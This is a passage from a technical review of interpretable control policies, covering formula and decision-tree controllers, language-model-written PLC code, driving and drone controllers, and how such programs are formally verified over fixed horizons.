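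Hein and Labisch kept the template's PID controller for safety and acceptance, and used the formula to set the controller's target temperature. A plant normally holds this target constant, so its logs don't show what happens when it changes. Hein and Labisch therefore ran 100 simulated batches and changed the target once in each, at a random moment. Such step tests are common in process optimisation, but running them on a real plant would have meant disturbing 100 batches.

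A neural network learned the reactor's behaviour from these batches, and the search then bred 500 formulas over 100 generations. The predicted error fell as the formulas grew more complex, up to a complexity of about 10, and then levelled off. After a discussion with process experts, Hein and Labisch chose a formula of complexity 9. They state it in normalised units. Converted to kelvins, it is

request = S + (S − T) − (T − T₃₀) − 6.47,

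where S is the temperature the operator wants, T the present temperature and T₃₀ the temperature 30 seconds ago. The formula asks for more heat if the tank is too cold and for less if the temperature is already rising. The constant lowers every request by about 6.5 K, presumably to allow for the heat of the reaction. In Structured Text, slightly simplified, the policy is:

```
Request := S;
IF BatchTime > 30 THEN
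    Request := T_30 - 2.0*(T - S) - 6.47;
END_IF;
IF Request < 352.0 THEN
    Request := 352.0;
ELSIF Request > 365.0 THEN
    Request := 365.0;
END_IF;
```

Hein and Labisch loaded their version into the Siemens control system as an ordinary building block and tested it at four temperatures. Compared with the template's PID controller at a constant setpoint, it cut the deviation from the target temperature by 33.5% at 358 K, 37.7% at 362 K and 30.1% at 365 K. At 352 K it cut the deviation by only 0.3%, because the formula can't output a lower setpoint. The baseline overshot badly at 358 K. Since the formula in effect adds a proportional and a derivative correction, retuning the PID controller might have achieved part of this gain, but the paper doesn't test that.

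The study contains no safety proof. The last lines of the program show that the requested temperature always stays between 352 and 365 K, but the reactor's actual temperature can overshoot the request. The evaluation used only the simulation model. Hein and Labisch note that a production plant would also need safety logic and a way to switch between manual and automatic operation. They call this straightforward and leave it out, although a safety engineer would ask about it first.

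### A real cart and a real pole

The 2020 study by Hein and colleagues tested only one of its methods on a physical machine. It first compared eight ways of designing a cart-pole controller in simulation, all using the same log of 10,000 steps. In the results below, lower penalties mean better control. The first column of numbers gives the penalty on a model learned from the log, and the second gives it on the simulator that produced the log.

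| Controller | Readable | Learned model | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear quadratic regulator (a textbook design) | yes | 2.23 | 3.01 |
| Two PID controllers, tuned by hand | yes | 2.03 | 3.04 |
| Fuzzy if-then rules, tuned by search | yes | 1.82 | 2.69 |
| Fuzzy if-then rules, evolved | yes | 1.81 | 2.80 |
| GPRL formula | yes | 1.88 | 2.71 |
| Neural policy | no | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| Neural estimate of future reward | no | 2.71 | 5.4 |
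| Fresh optimisation at every step | no | 1.25 | 4.20 |

The most flexible method, which searches for a new sequence of actions at every step, was by far the best on the learned model but among the worst on the simulator. It had exploited the model's errors, as the neural policy did in the earlier GPRL experiments on an industrial process. The readable controllers lost less performance when moved to the simulator, and they slightly outperformed the neural policy. Their advantage over the classical designs is harder to judge, because each of those is a single handmade design. One of the simpler GPRL formulas, found from data alone, closely resembles the textbook design, which control theory derives from a linear model. The formula weights the pole's angle 3.5 times as heavily as its angular velocity, compared with 3.8 times in the textbook design.

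The physical cart-pole had an inexpensive ultrasonic sensor for position and a low-cost angle sensor. Both were noisy, and neither measured velocity. To compensate, the policy could use the last ten values of five quantities. A person drove the cart with a game pad to generate about 17,000 samples, and GPRL found this formula for the force:

force = 25·θ(0) − θ(9) / (0.65 + ω(8)) + x(7) + v(1)

Here θ is the pole's angle, ω its angular velocity, x the cart's position and v its velocity, and the number in brackets is how many steps ago the reading was taken. The formula balanced the pole on the first attempt. Hein and colleagues support this with a video but give no figures for how long or how reliably the pole stayed balanced, and they did not try the other controllers on the machine.

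The formula also divides by zero if the angular velocity eight steps ago was −0.65, and beyond that value its second term changes sign. Hein and colleagues do not discuss this fault, and the pole may never have moved that way in their trials.

### Houses, wind farms and the missing plant

The nearest thing to a deployment is a test on household electrical equipment. *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning* (Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues, 2024) compared controllers on four reproductions of houses, each with a real battery, solar panels and equipment that imitated the household's consumption and a car charger. Its decision-tree method, TreeC, searches for trees directly instead of copying another controller. TreeC's electricity costs were within 0.6% of the costs under simple hand-written rules and under model predictive control, which plans ahead with a model of the system.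 A reinforcement learning controller with a safety layer cost 25.5% more, but it was still in training. The tree worked on real equipment but had practically no cost advantage over the simple rules.

Later TreeC work, still in simulation, covers equipment that is harder to control. *Should Belgians Install an Advanced Energy Management System in Their Electrified Dwelling?* (2026) describes decision trees that control a heat pump, a water heater and a car charger, and can test up to 23 different inputs. A companion paper, *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026), found only two notable earlier studies that used machine learning to build decision-tree energy controllers. Both trained the tree to copy another controller.

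Copying a neural policy into a readable one is still useful for larger installations. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) uses records from Norther, a Belgian offshore wind farm, to train a controller that reduces the charges a farm pays when its output differs from its schedule. The neural policy cut these costs by 93%. The readable policy distilled from it cut them by 82% and did better than both a distilled decision tree and the price-threshold rule that the industry often uses. The controller ran only in a simulator. According to the paper, neural controllers can't run on an actual wind farm because they are opaque.

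Some learned controllers without a readable form have been used in real installations. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested both approaches in the field for residential heating and cooling. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) analyses a reinforcement learning controller on a real industrial energy system. The controller ran stably, but the trials began from different conditions, so its results are hard to compare with those of the rule-based controller. The paper also warns that operators may be reluctant to accept a controller that behaves differently from the rules they know. A readable policy might reduce that reluctance, but none of these studies has yet used one to control an occupied building or a producing plant, though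 companies may be running such policies without publishing the fact.

### Can a language model write the control code?

Language models can write readable factory controllers in Structured Text from a description of the task, without a reward or a training run on the plant. According to *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026), several manufacturers already sell programming assistants of this kind, and one research system loads the diagrams it generates onto an automation controller. The paper's own assistant needs a person's approval first, because a wrong command can damage equipment and stop production.

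Getting generated code to work correctly is now harder than getting it to compile. Yang and colleagues' AutoPLC gives a language model examples and function descriptions for the right dialect, then has it correct any compiler errors. More than 90% of its programs compiled on a benchmark of 914 tasks, compared with between 15% and 58% for the same model by itself. But when they ran 71 of the compiled programs on test cases, only 35 passed all of their tests. Experienced engineers gave the compiled programs they reviewed an average of 4.5 out of 5 for safety, but one objected that a program did not guard against a frequency of zero or below, which could cause a runtime error.

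*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connects each program to a simulated plant, because a program's outputs in a factory change its later inputs, and a test case only checks outputs for given inputs. Its 100 tasks involve machines such as grippers, conveyors and lifts, and each program is tested under several conditions, such as a gripper that closes more slowly. A program that waits for a fixed time before lifting may then leave the workpiece behind. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (2026) did best at direct generation. It succeeded in 84% of cases on both easy and medium tasks, but in only 25% on hard ones, where independent jobs share equipment. On hard motion-control tasks, 65% of its runs broke a safety rule.

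Programs that passed a basic check of syntax and signals often still failed in the plant. Among the GPT-5.5 cases that passed, 37% ended in a failed task, a broken safety rule or both. Kim and colleagues doubled the final deadlines, but this fixed only 45 of 2,429 cases in which a program had not finished properly in time.

Formal checks did not reliably close this gap either. Kim and colleagues adapted four published workflows that add compilers, tests or formal verification to the language model, and none consistently improved on GPT-5.5 alone. In one workflow, 11 programs passed all their property checks, and these succeeded in 37 of 40 cases without breaking a safety rule. However, verification timed out on 69 of the 100 tasks, so the 11 may have been among the easier ones.

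In one of the failures, a program was correctly proved to satisfy its properties but could not do its task, because the language model had misinterpreted a sensor signal. The task was to release a workpiece onto a receiver. The signal, X22, turns on when the receiver has got the workpiece, but the model took it to mean that the receiver was ready. It wrote a program that opens the gripper only when X22 is on. It made the same mistake in the properties to verify, one of which required X22 to be on whenever the gripper opened. In the simulated plant, X22 could turn on only after the gripper had opened, so the gripper stayed shut for all 1,600 scans in each of three conditions.

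The verifier had no model of the plant, so it assumed that X22 could take any value at any time. The properties were true under that assumption. The program also broke no safety rule, because the gripper never opened and so could not drop anything. Checking a reach property against a model of the plant would have exposed the fault. A person who knew the sensor and wrote the properties independently might also have exposed it. Test cases from a language model carry a similar risk. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of such checks, reports that generated tests execute most statements of simpler control blocks but often contain errors.

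PLCWorld is a simulation. Its reference programs solved every case, and four practitioners reviewed the tasks, but Kim and colleagues have not compared its plant responses with measurements from physical equipment. The simulation also leaves out contact forces and deformation, so a real gripper can fail in ways the benchmark can't reproduce.

### Recovering a program from its recordings

Many plants run on old PLC programs whose source code has been lost. Chang and Khan tested whether a language model, Claude, can reconstruct such a program from its recorded inputs and outputs, which is a form of distillation with the existing controller as the teacher. Claude receives a summary of the recording and writes a program. The software then replays the recorded inputs through this program and returns any mismatches. Claude can request up to three of these checks.

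Of 47 programs, 43 reproduced their recording exactly. On new random inputs, the outputs agreed with the original in 94% of scans on average. A classical method that builds a table of states and transitions matched the recordings just as well but dropped to 40% on new inputs, mainly because it can't represent a timer compactly.

Chang and Khan then designed inputs to trigger rare behaviour, such as a reset after a fault or a counter at its limit. Average agreement fell to 83%, and one pulse generator that had looked perfect fell to 13%. Most of the errors were in branches that the recording had never exercised. Giving the model a second recording that exercised those branches raised agreement on new rare-case inputs from 80% to 98% for the 31 programs that needed it. A plant's archive has the same weakness, because it holds years of normal running but perhaps no emergency shutdowns. A program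 recovered from it is therefore least reliable in the branches that matter most for safety.

One test used measurements from a physical Siemens controller running a simulated water-treatment process. From 24 hours of data, the model recovered the rules for a pump and a valve, including the power-plant load above which the pump switches off. On 64 hours of unseen data, the recovered program explained more than 99% of the variation in both commands. It also flagged the one attack that manipulated the pump, with 12 false alarms. All 12 occurred when the load was within 1 MW of the switching point, which suggests that the real controller used a signal missing from the recording. Chang and Khan only compared the program's output with the data and did not let it control the pump, so its mistakes could raise false alarms but could not affect the equipment.

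## How far have they come in cars and drones?

In simulated driving, readable programs have matched or beaten the neural networks that researchers compared them with. There is much less evidence from real vehicles, and the strong flight results all come from neural networks. A program that drives or flies badly is not worth the effort of a proof, and cars and drones are harder to control well than heating. A heating controller that acts every 15 minutes has time to correct a poor choice, but a small drone can flip over in well under a second, and its controller may run 500 times a second.

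Progress depends largely on which layer of control the program handles, since vehicles usually have several. An upper layer selects an action, such as changing lanes, perhaps once a second. A middle layer turns that action into a target, such as a steering angle, and a fast bottom layer drives the motors. The bottom layer is often readable already. In *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a neural policy flies a Crazyflie, a small quadrotor (a drone with four propellers). The network outputs only a total thrust and rates of rotation, which ordinary PID formulas on board then carry out.

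### Choosing a lane on a simulated motorway

*ADRD* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to write the upper layer for a car. As planner, the model writes driving tactics in English, each with a condition for its use and a priority. For example, when the car ahead is too close and the gap is shrinking fast, one tactic is to change lanes if the next lane has room and otherwise slow down. As coder, the model turns the tactics into a Python function that works as a decision tree and drives the car in highway-env, a motorway simulator. After a crash, the model acts as summariser: it reads a record of the crash, decides whether the tactic or the code was at fault, and suggests a correction for the next round.

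Each second, the finished program picks one of five actions: speed up, slow down, move left, move right or carry on. Zeng and colleagues compared it with a PPO network and with DiLu, a system that asks the language model for a new decision at every step. They measured how long each one drove safely, averaged over 20 random scenarios:

| Traffic | PPO network | DiLu | ADRD program |
|---|---|---|---|
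| 4 lanes, density 2.0 | 10.90 s | 23.00 s | 25.15 s |
| 5 lanes, density 2.5 | 8.60 s | 16.00 s | 16.75 s |
| 6 lanes, density 3.0 | 5.50 s | 10.10 s | 13.55 s |

The program came first in all three conditions, but the comparison overstates its advantage. The PPO network had only 90,000 training steps, which is very few for this kind of learning. DiLu came close in the two easier conditions, and with 20 scenarios each, the difference may be due to chance. The program's clearest advantage over DiLu is speed. It took less than a microsecond per decision, while DiLu took 12 to 14 seconds, which is too slow to drive a real car because decisions were due every second.

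None of the three drove safely enough for a road. A run ends when something dangerous happens or when it reaches a time limit. The limit must be at least 25.15 seconds, the highest average run time, because an average can't exceed the limit. If the limit was the same in all traffic, at least 10 of the program's 20 runs in the densest traffic ended in danger. Some of these may have been unavoidable, because the simulated car can't drive slower than 20 m/s (72 km/h). We can also conclude less from these results about real cars, which can brake to a stop.

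The programs also became harder to read as traffic grew denser. With instructions to drive aggressively, the language model produced a tree with 49 nodes and a depth of 10 at a density of 0.75. At 1.25, still much lighter traffic than in the comparison above, the tree had 65 nodes and a depth of 34, so anyone who wants to know why the car changed lanes may have to follow 34 conditions in a row. Instructions to drive conservatively gave a shallower tree.

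### Programs on real wheels

Researchers have run readable programs on real wheeled robots, mostly in the upper layer. In *Iterative Program Synthesis for Adaptable Social Navigation*, Holtz, Andrews and colleagues (2021) learn programs that decide how a robot should move among people. They start from human demonstrations and extend the program to handle new situations, such as a locked door. They report that the programs moved from simulation to real robots "with minimal effort" and needed orders of magnitude less data than other learning methods. An earlier system, in *Robot Action Selection Learning via Layered Dimension Informed Program Synthesis* (2020), also built its programs in simulation. After a few human corrections, they worked almost as well on real robots as in simulation. In both systems, the program selects among skills the robot already has, and other software keeps the robot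 stable.

Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) came closest to actual driving in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*. They trained decision trees that output continuous commands, such as acceleration or steering angle, and demonstrated one in a scenario with 14 physical robot cars. This shows that a learned tree can run on hardware, though a demonstration with small robots is far from a road test.

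Learned policies have also raced scaled cars. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) uses a one-eighth-scale car on an L-shaped track 17 metres long and one metre wide. The policy sets a steering angle and a wheel speed, and a PID loop in the motor electronics holds that speed. A readable program could replace the policy without changing the PID loop, but a limited literature search found nobody who had tried this on such a car.

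### One evolved program in the air

The search found no learned tree, formula or program that had flown a real quadrotor. The nearest result dates from 2014 and concerns a flapping-wing aircraft, the DelFly Explorer, which weighs 20 grams and carries two tiny cameras. In *Behaviour Trees for Evolutionary Robotics*, Scheper, Tijmons and colleagues evolved a program for it to search a square room for an open window and fly through it.

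The program is a behaviour tree, a format that game developers use for computer-controlled characters. Every node returns success or failure. A sequence node runs its branches in order until one fails, so a condition followed by an action works as an if-then rule. A selector node runs its branches until one succeeds, so it tries such rules in order of priority. The DelFly's tree reads four numbers computed from the camera images, including the window's horizontal position, and compares them with thresholds to set the rudder, but it doesn't control height.

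In simulation, the evolved tree got through the window in 88% of attempts. On the real aircraft, after people had adjusted it by hand, it succeeded in 54%, compared with 46% for a tree that a person had written and tuned. The drop is unsurprising because the simulator used a rough model of an older DelFly that steers with a rudder, whereas the Explorer steers with ailerons. Scheper and colleagues argue that a readable program makes adjustment by hand possible, while a network would normally need retraining. This is a practical benefit of readability that is separate from proofs, although they did not test a network to compare the effort.

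For quadrotors, researchers have searched for formulas that describe the drone itself. Such a formula could serve as the plant model in a proof. *Neuro-Evolutionary Approach to Physics-Aware Symbolic Regression* (2025) uses about 25 seconds of flight data from a real Parrot Bebop 2, flown by a conventional controller, to find a formula that predicts the drone's next forward speed from its present speed and pitch angle. *A Symbolic Regression Method for Dynamic Modeling and Control of Quadrotor UAVs* (2021) also designs a controller from such a formula, but tests it only in simulation.

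### What neural networks do on real quadrotors

A program for a quadrotor would have to compete with networks that are small, need little compute and fly well. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained 1,000 networks in simulation, each for a quadrotor with a different mass, size and motor response, and then trained a single network with 2,084 parameters to imitate them all. VIPER makes a tree from a neural teacher in much the same way, but RAPTOR's student is a network with a memory, which lets it adapt to an unfamiliar drone within a fraction of a second.

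Eschmann and colleagues flew this one network on ten real quadrotors weighing between 32 grams and 2.4 kilograms. The drones strayed from a figure-eight path by 0.11 metres on average when they flew it in ten seconds, and by 0.20 metres when they flew the same kind of course in 5.5 seconds. On a Crazyflie, the network's error was 0.19 metres, compared with 0.17 for a network trained for that drone alone. Outdoors, it flew at up to 10 m/s in equally fast gusts. It also recovered after someone hit a hovering drone from below, tilting it more than 90 degrees. Even on the smallest drones, it needed less than a tenth of the available computing power.

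The network is hard to read because nearly every parameter influences every command, not because of its size. The heating tree for Tucson was about as large, but an engineer can correct one of its leaves without affecting the rest.

Networks can also fly drones much faster. Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025), in *SkyDreamer*, trained a policy that turns processed camera images directly into motor commands. It ran entirely on board and reached 21 m/s and accelerations of 6 g on real race tracks. They also report that another neural controller beat human world champions at a drone-racing championship in 2025. They call SkyDreamer interpretable, but in a narrower sense than this report does. Software can decode the network's estimates of the drone's position, speed and condition, but people can't read the rule that turns those estimates into motor commands.

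A program that replaced one of these networks could share its weaknesses. Eschmann and colleagues found that some of the drones they tested bobbed slowly up and down, and they could reproduce this in simulation by delaying the velocity reading by 10 to 30 milliseconds. *REFLEX* (2026) points out that several networks running on flight controllers rely on estimates of position and velocity, which a collision can corrupt. A wrong velocity estimate could also make a decision tree take the wrong branch.

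Another reason some of the newest flight controllers are harder to verify is that they keep learning in the air. In *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026) developed a controller that raised its peak speed from 2.0 to 7.3 m/s in about 100 seconds of flight. Its network changes as it learns, so a proof about the original network would no longer apply after the first update.

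### Why a tree's commands jump

Smooth commands save power and reduce wear on the motors of a real drone. *How to Train your Quadrotor* (2020) describes neural controllers whose training rewarded smoothness. On a real quadrotor, they gave smoother motor commands than a PID controller and drew less current. An ordinary decision tree's command, by contrast, jumps whenever the state crosses from one leaf to another, as the cruise-control tree's throttle did on a hill.

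Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, define the resulting loss, the quantisation error, as

e(s) = π_T(s) − π_S(s),

where π_T(s) is the smooth teacher's command in state s and π_S(s) is the tree's. Suppose that the teacher balances a pole with forces between −3 and 3, and that the tree divides this range evenly among eight leaves. Each leaf then covers a band 0.75 wide. If its output lies in the middle of the band, the error can reach 0.375, and the command jumps by 0.75 from one leaf to the next. The two middle leaves push with −0.375 and 0.375, so no leaf applies zero force. When the pole is nearly upright, the teacher does almost nothing, but the tree has to push it one way or the other. The pole swings past upright, the tree pushes back, and the cycle repeats.

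Adding leaves reduces the error, but slowly when there are several variables. A full tree with seven levels has 128 leaves. If it divides four state variables equally finely, each variable gets only about three intervals.

Al-Tamari and Kadour, in a student project on a simulated pendulum, deal with this by giving the tree an extra input, which they call pole urgency:

P = θ + K·ω,

where θ is the pole's angle, ω its angular velocity and K a constant. A pole that leans right but is swinging back quickly is less urgent than one that leans right and is still falling. An ordinary tree can only approximate this relationship with a staircase of tests on θ and ω, whereas a single test on P captures it. DiPRL's one-line program for CartPole combines the same two variables in its weighted sum.

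With this input, a tree of depth 7 kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in 50 out of 50 simulated runs, as its neural teacher did. But the force switched rapidly between directions, and Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that this could wear out real hardware. They also claim that the runs prove the pole's motion stays bounded, but 50 runs can't prove that. They report both that the pole swings to about ±0.5 radians and that it stays within the failure limit of ±0.209. These can't both be true, because a swing of 0.5 radians would have ended the runs early.

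For future work, they suggest smoothing the tree's output with a low-pass filter. The filter might send the motor 80% of its previous command plus 20% of the tree's new one. A jump of 0.75 would then start with a step of 0.15 and take five steps to reach 0.5. The motor gets a gentler signal, but the controller reacts later, which is risky if the pole is already falling. Any proof would also need an extra variable for the previous command.

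Paleja and colleagues instead put a linear formula in each leaf, which computes the command as a weighted sum of a few inputs. Every test still compares one variable with a threshold. In their example for a simulated lunar lander, each formula uses just one input. The command can now change gradually within a leaf, though it can still jump at the borders between leaves. If the teacher is smooth, halving the width of a leaf halves the largest error when the output is fixed, but cuts it to about a quarter when the output is a well-fitted linear formula.

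They also avoid converting a soft program to a hard one, the step that ruined the hurdle-jumping policy in π-PRL. Their tree chooses its actions with hard tests even during training, and uses the soft versions only to calculate the gradient. In the driving scenarios, the trees performed as well as the alternatives or up to 33% better, with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than the deep networks.

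Formulas in the leaves need not make verification much harder. A linear formula takes its largest and smallest values at the corners of the leaf's box, so its command is easy to bound. Formulas do make the tree harder to read. An extended version of the work, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), adds two driving tasks with realistic lane layouts and says that large trees may be difficult for end users. It also says that nobody knows how tree depth and formula length together affect readability, which makes both hard to choose.

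### Do programs cope better with new conditions?

A vehicle will meet roads and weather that its training did not include, so it would be a strong argument for programs if they handled new conditions better than networks. The racing experiments by Verma and colleagues seemed to show this, because the program finished four unfamiliar tracks and the networks crashed on all of them. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) re-examined that experiment and three other papers with similar claims, and concluded that much of the difference came from how researchers had trained the networks.

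On the race track, they suspected that the networks crashed because they drove faster. The reward for each moment of driving was

β·V·cos θ − |V·sin θ| − V·|d|,

where V is the car's speed, θ its angle to the track and d its distance from the centre line. For a car that points straight along the track, this comes to V × (β − |d|). In the original experiments β was 1, so going faster earned more reward as long as |d| was below 1. Rajabpour and colleagues set β to 0.5. Speed now pays only within half that distance, which gives the network a reason to slow down before a bend that could carry it wide. The table compares lap times in minutes and seconds, with the number of successful networks in brackets:

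| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (10 of 13) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (9 of 13) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (4 of 4) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (4 of 4) |

The cautious networks could handle new tracks and were faster than the program on the two hardest ones, but they were less dependable. Only 13 of 30 networks learned to complete G-Track-1, and only 4 of 15 learned Aalborg. An engineer can discard the networks that fail in training, but cannot tell in advance which of the remaining 13 will crash on E-Road. The program finished the new tracks in all three of its training runs.

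The second comparison uses Karel, a set of puzzles in which a simple robot moves around a grid. In the original experiments, one kind of network saw the whole grid, while the programs could only check the cells around the robot. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same restricted view, plus its own last action so it could tell whether it was going up or down a staircase. The network trained on grids of at most 12 by 12 cells. On grids of 100 by 100, it got full marks on four of the five tasks, while the programs did so on only two. The programs' original advantage may therefore have come from their restricted view rather than from being programs. That view may help because it leaves out details that happen to match the right action in training but not elsewhere.

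Changing the training did not help on the third benchmark, where a car has to leave a tight parking space. The policies were trained on gaps of 12 to 13.5 units and then tested on gaps of 11 to 12. On the narrower gaps, the programs succeeded in 16% of attempts and the networks in 18%, and neither result would be acceptable in a real car. However, two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases, while none of the 15 networks did.

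Rajabpour and colleagues also suspect that the racing programs generalised only because they drove slowly, and that faster programs would crash too, but they did not test this. If they are right, a short program's limited skill accidentally provides a safety margin that a designer could also create through the reward. The case for using programs in vehicles would then depend mainly on whether people can read them and prove things about them.

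Despite this, Rajabpour and colleagues expect programs to outperform neural networks on tasks that need an algorithm that is hard for networks to learn. Their example is finding the shortest path through a large maze with few walls, which requires keeping a list of places still to explore. A language model was repeatedly asked to improve a Python program, and after 21 rounds it arrived at breadth-first search, a textbook method. The program solved every maze, including ones with 25 times the area of those used in training. Networks with memory averaged 0.11 out of 1 on the larger mazes.

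The comparison is not quite fair, because the language model had probably seen breadth-first search many times in training. The method also assumes that the searcher can jump between distant cells, which no vehicle can do. A delivery drone could use such a program to plan a route on a map, but would still need a controller to fly the route.

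## How is a program proved safe over a fixed number of steps?

A simulation follows one run from one start state. CartPole has infinitely many start states, so simulations cannot cover them all, and a proof has to handle them together. For a fixed number of steps, researchers either write out all possible runs as one large set of conditions and have a solver search for an unsafe run, or compute, step by step, a region that contains every state the closed loop can reach.

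Many published checks cover only a single decision. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls these checks step-wise, and only three of the methods in its overview table go further. The test that every cold-room leaf of the heating tree commands heat was step-wise. Bastani and colleagues ran another step-wise check on a 769-node tree that plays Pong, computing how far the game state could shift before the tree chose a different move. This took just under 3 seconds for each of five states. For a neural policy, the verification tool Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Neither result shows who wins the game, because that depends on where the ball goes after the decision.

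### Unrolling the loop for a solver

An SMT solver is software that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. A small example shows how it can check a closed loop. A cart has position x and velocity v, and its policy pushes with a = −1 if x is above 0 and with a = +1 otherwise. Each step changes the state as follows:

new x = x + 0.1·v
new v = v + 0.1·a

The cart starts with x between −0.1 and 0.1 and v between 0 and 0.2. To unroll the loop, an engineer gives every step its own copy of the variables and links each copy to the next:

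x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1·v(t), and
either x(t) > 0 and v(t+1) = v(t) − 0.1,
or x(t) ≤ 0 and v(t+1) = v(t) + 0.1.

The engineer then adds the start box and the opposite of the safety property, for example, that x exceeds 0.2 at some step. If the solver finds values that meet all the conditions, they describe a counterexample, which is a complete run that violates the property. If the solver shows that no such values exist, the policy is safe over that number of steps.

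The "either … or" makes the proof difficult because each step multiplies the number of possible sequences of choices. With two leaves, there are 1,024 sequences over ten steps and about 10⁶⁰ over 200. A solver can rule out most of them in groups, but in the worst case its work still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Bastani and colleagues applied this method to a version of CartPole in which the cart must move right while keeping the pole up. Their tree, extracted with VIPER, had one test and two leaves. The solver Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole stays within the permitted angle from every start state with all four variables within ±0.05.

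The proof covers ten steps, which is a fifth of a second at the benchmark's usual rate. In standard CartPole, a controller that always pushed the same way would drop the pole in about that time, so the result rules out only gross mistakes. The proof also replaces the equations of motion with a linear approximation, which is good while the pole is nearly upright. It doesn't bound the approximation error, so strictly speaking it applies to a slightly different system.

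A toy version of Pong needed no such approximation, because its ball moves in straight lines and bounces without losing speed. The safety requirement is that the paddle at the bottom of the screen never misses the ball. The screen is 20 units high and the ball rises or falls by at least one unit per step, so a ball that starts in the upper half must return there within 40 steps unless the paddle misses it. A proof for 40 steps therefore covers the whole game, because the same argument applies each time the ball returns.

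The 31-node tree had played perfectly in tests, but Z3 found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moves back and forth and can miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues found the bad decision in the tree and corrected it by adding one test at the top. Lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 also worked, and Z3 proved each repaired version safe in under 5 seconds. The neural teacher did not have this fault, but they could not tell whether it had others.

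A longer run can be unrolled a few steps at a time, with each stage starting from the set of states that the previous one could reach. Each solver query is then much smaller, but any error in one set carries over to the next. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) compares this method with unrolling the whole run at once. A faster solver can also help, and *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* checks policies made of many trees with Veritas, a tool built for trees, instead of general SMT queries.

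### Moving a whole box of states

The second technique, set propagation, is a form of reachability analysis that moves whole regions of states through the loop and needs no solver. In the cart example, the policy changes its action at x = 0, and the start box extends to both sides of that point. The software therefore cuts the box at x = 0 and then moves each half separately.

In the left half, x runs from −0.1 to 0 and the push is +1. The smallest possible new x is −0.1 + 0.1 × 0 = −0.1, and the largest is 0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The velocity rises by 0.1 throughout. The right half works the same way with a push of −1. The box from the left half now extends past x = 0, so the software has to cut it again, and this produces a third box at the next step:

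| Step | Box | x | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | left half of the start box | −0.1 to 0 | 0 to 0.2 |
| 0 | right half of the start box | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 |
| 1 | A, from the left half | −0.1 to 0.02 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| 1 | B, from the right half | 0 to 0.12 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| 2 | from the part of A with x ≤ 0 | −0.09 to 0.03 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| 2 | from the part of A with x > 0 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.2 |
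| 2 | from B | −0.01 to 0.13 | −0.2 to 0 |

The largest x in the table is 0.13, so the seven boxes prove that x stays below 0.2 for two steps from all of the infinitely many start states. But two of the three boxes at step 2 again straddle zero, so step 3 has five boxes. With L leaves and k steps, the number of boxes can reach Lᵏ, which is the same growth as with the solver.

### Why "unsafe" can be a false alarm

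Box A is larger than the set of states the cart can reach. If states with x below −0.09 and v above 0.25 are forbidden, the software reports a possible violation because Box A overlaps this region. But a cart that ends the first step with v above 0.25 must have started it with v above 0.15, so it moved right by more than 0.015 and ended to the right of −0.085. No run therefore enters the forbidden region in that step. Box A overlaps the region only because a box records the range of each variable separately, without recording how x and v are related.

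An over-approximation is a computed set that contains every state the system can reach and possibly some it can't. If this set contains no forbidden states, the system is proved safe. If it overlaps the forbidden region, the result is usually inconclusive, because the overlap may consist entirely of states that no run reaches. The set proves a violation only if it lies entirely inside the forbidden region. The usual response to an inconclusive result is to split the box of starting states into smaller boxes and try again, which takes more computation.

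Another remedy is to represent the set as a zonotope, which contains every point reached by starting at a centre and adding a few vectors, called generators, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. The left half of the start box has its centre at (−0.05, 0.1) and the generators (0.05, 0) and (0, 0.1). After one step, the centre is (−0.04, 0.2) and the generators are (0.05, 0) and (0.01, 0.1). The second generator is now slanted because faster carts have moved further. The zonotope captures this relationship exactly, so the false alarm disappears.

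The next cut causes the same problem, because the part of this parallelogram to the right of x = 0 is a triangle. A zonotope is always symmetric about its center, so the software has to enclose the triangle in a larger zonotope. A test on a single variable splits a box exactly into two boxes, so boxes suit a policy that switches often. Zonotopes are better for a plant whose variables depend strongly on one another.

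The errors accumulate over time whatever the shape of the set. A set that is slightly too large may extend into a neighbouring leaf's region, and the software then follows the extra piece using an action that the real controller would never have taken there. Marzari and colleagues describe how error also grows with the horizon for neural policies.

### Between the control steps

A drone may be inside its safety corridor at every control step and yet leave it briefly in between, so checking states only at those steps can miss a violation. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, were the first to verify decision-tree policies with the motion between steps included. They describe the states over each control period with a polynomial in time plus an interval that bounds the error. At the end of the period, they pass the set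 of states down the tree. They cut the set only if it reaches leaves with different actions, and then replace each piece with a box. Using these boxes is their main source of error.

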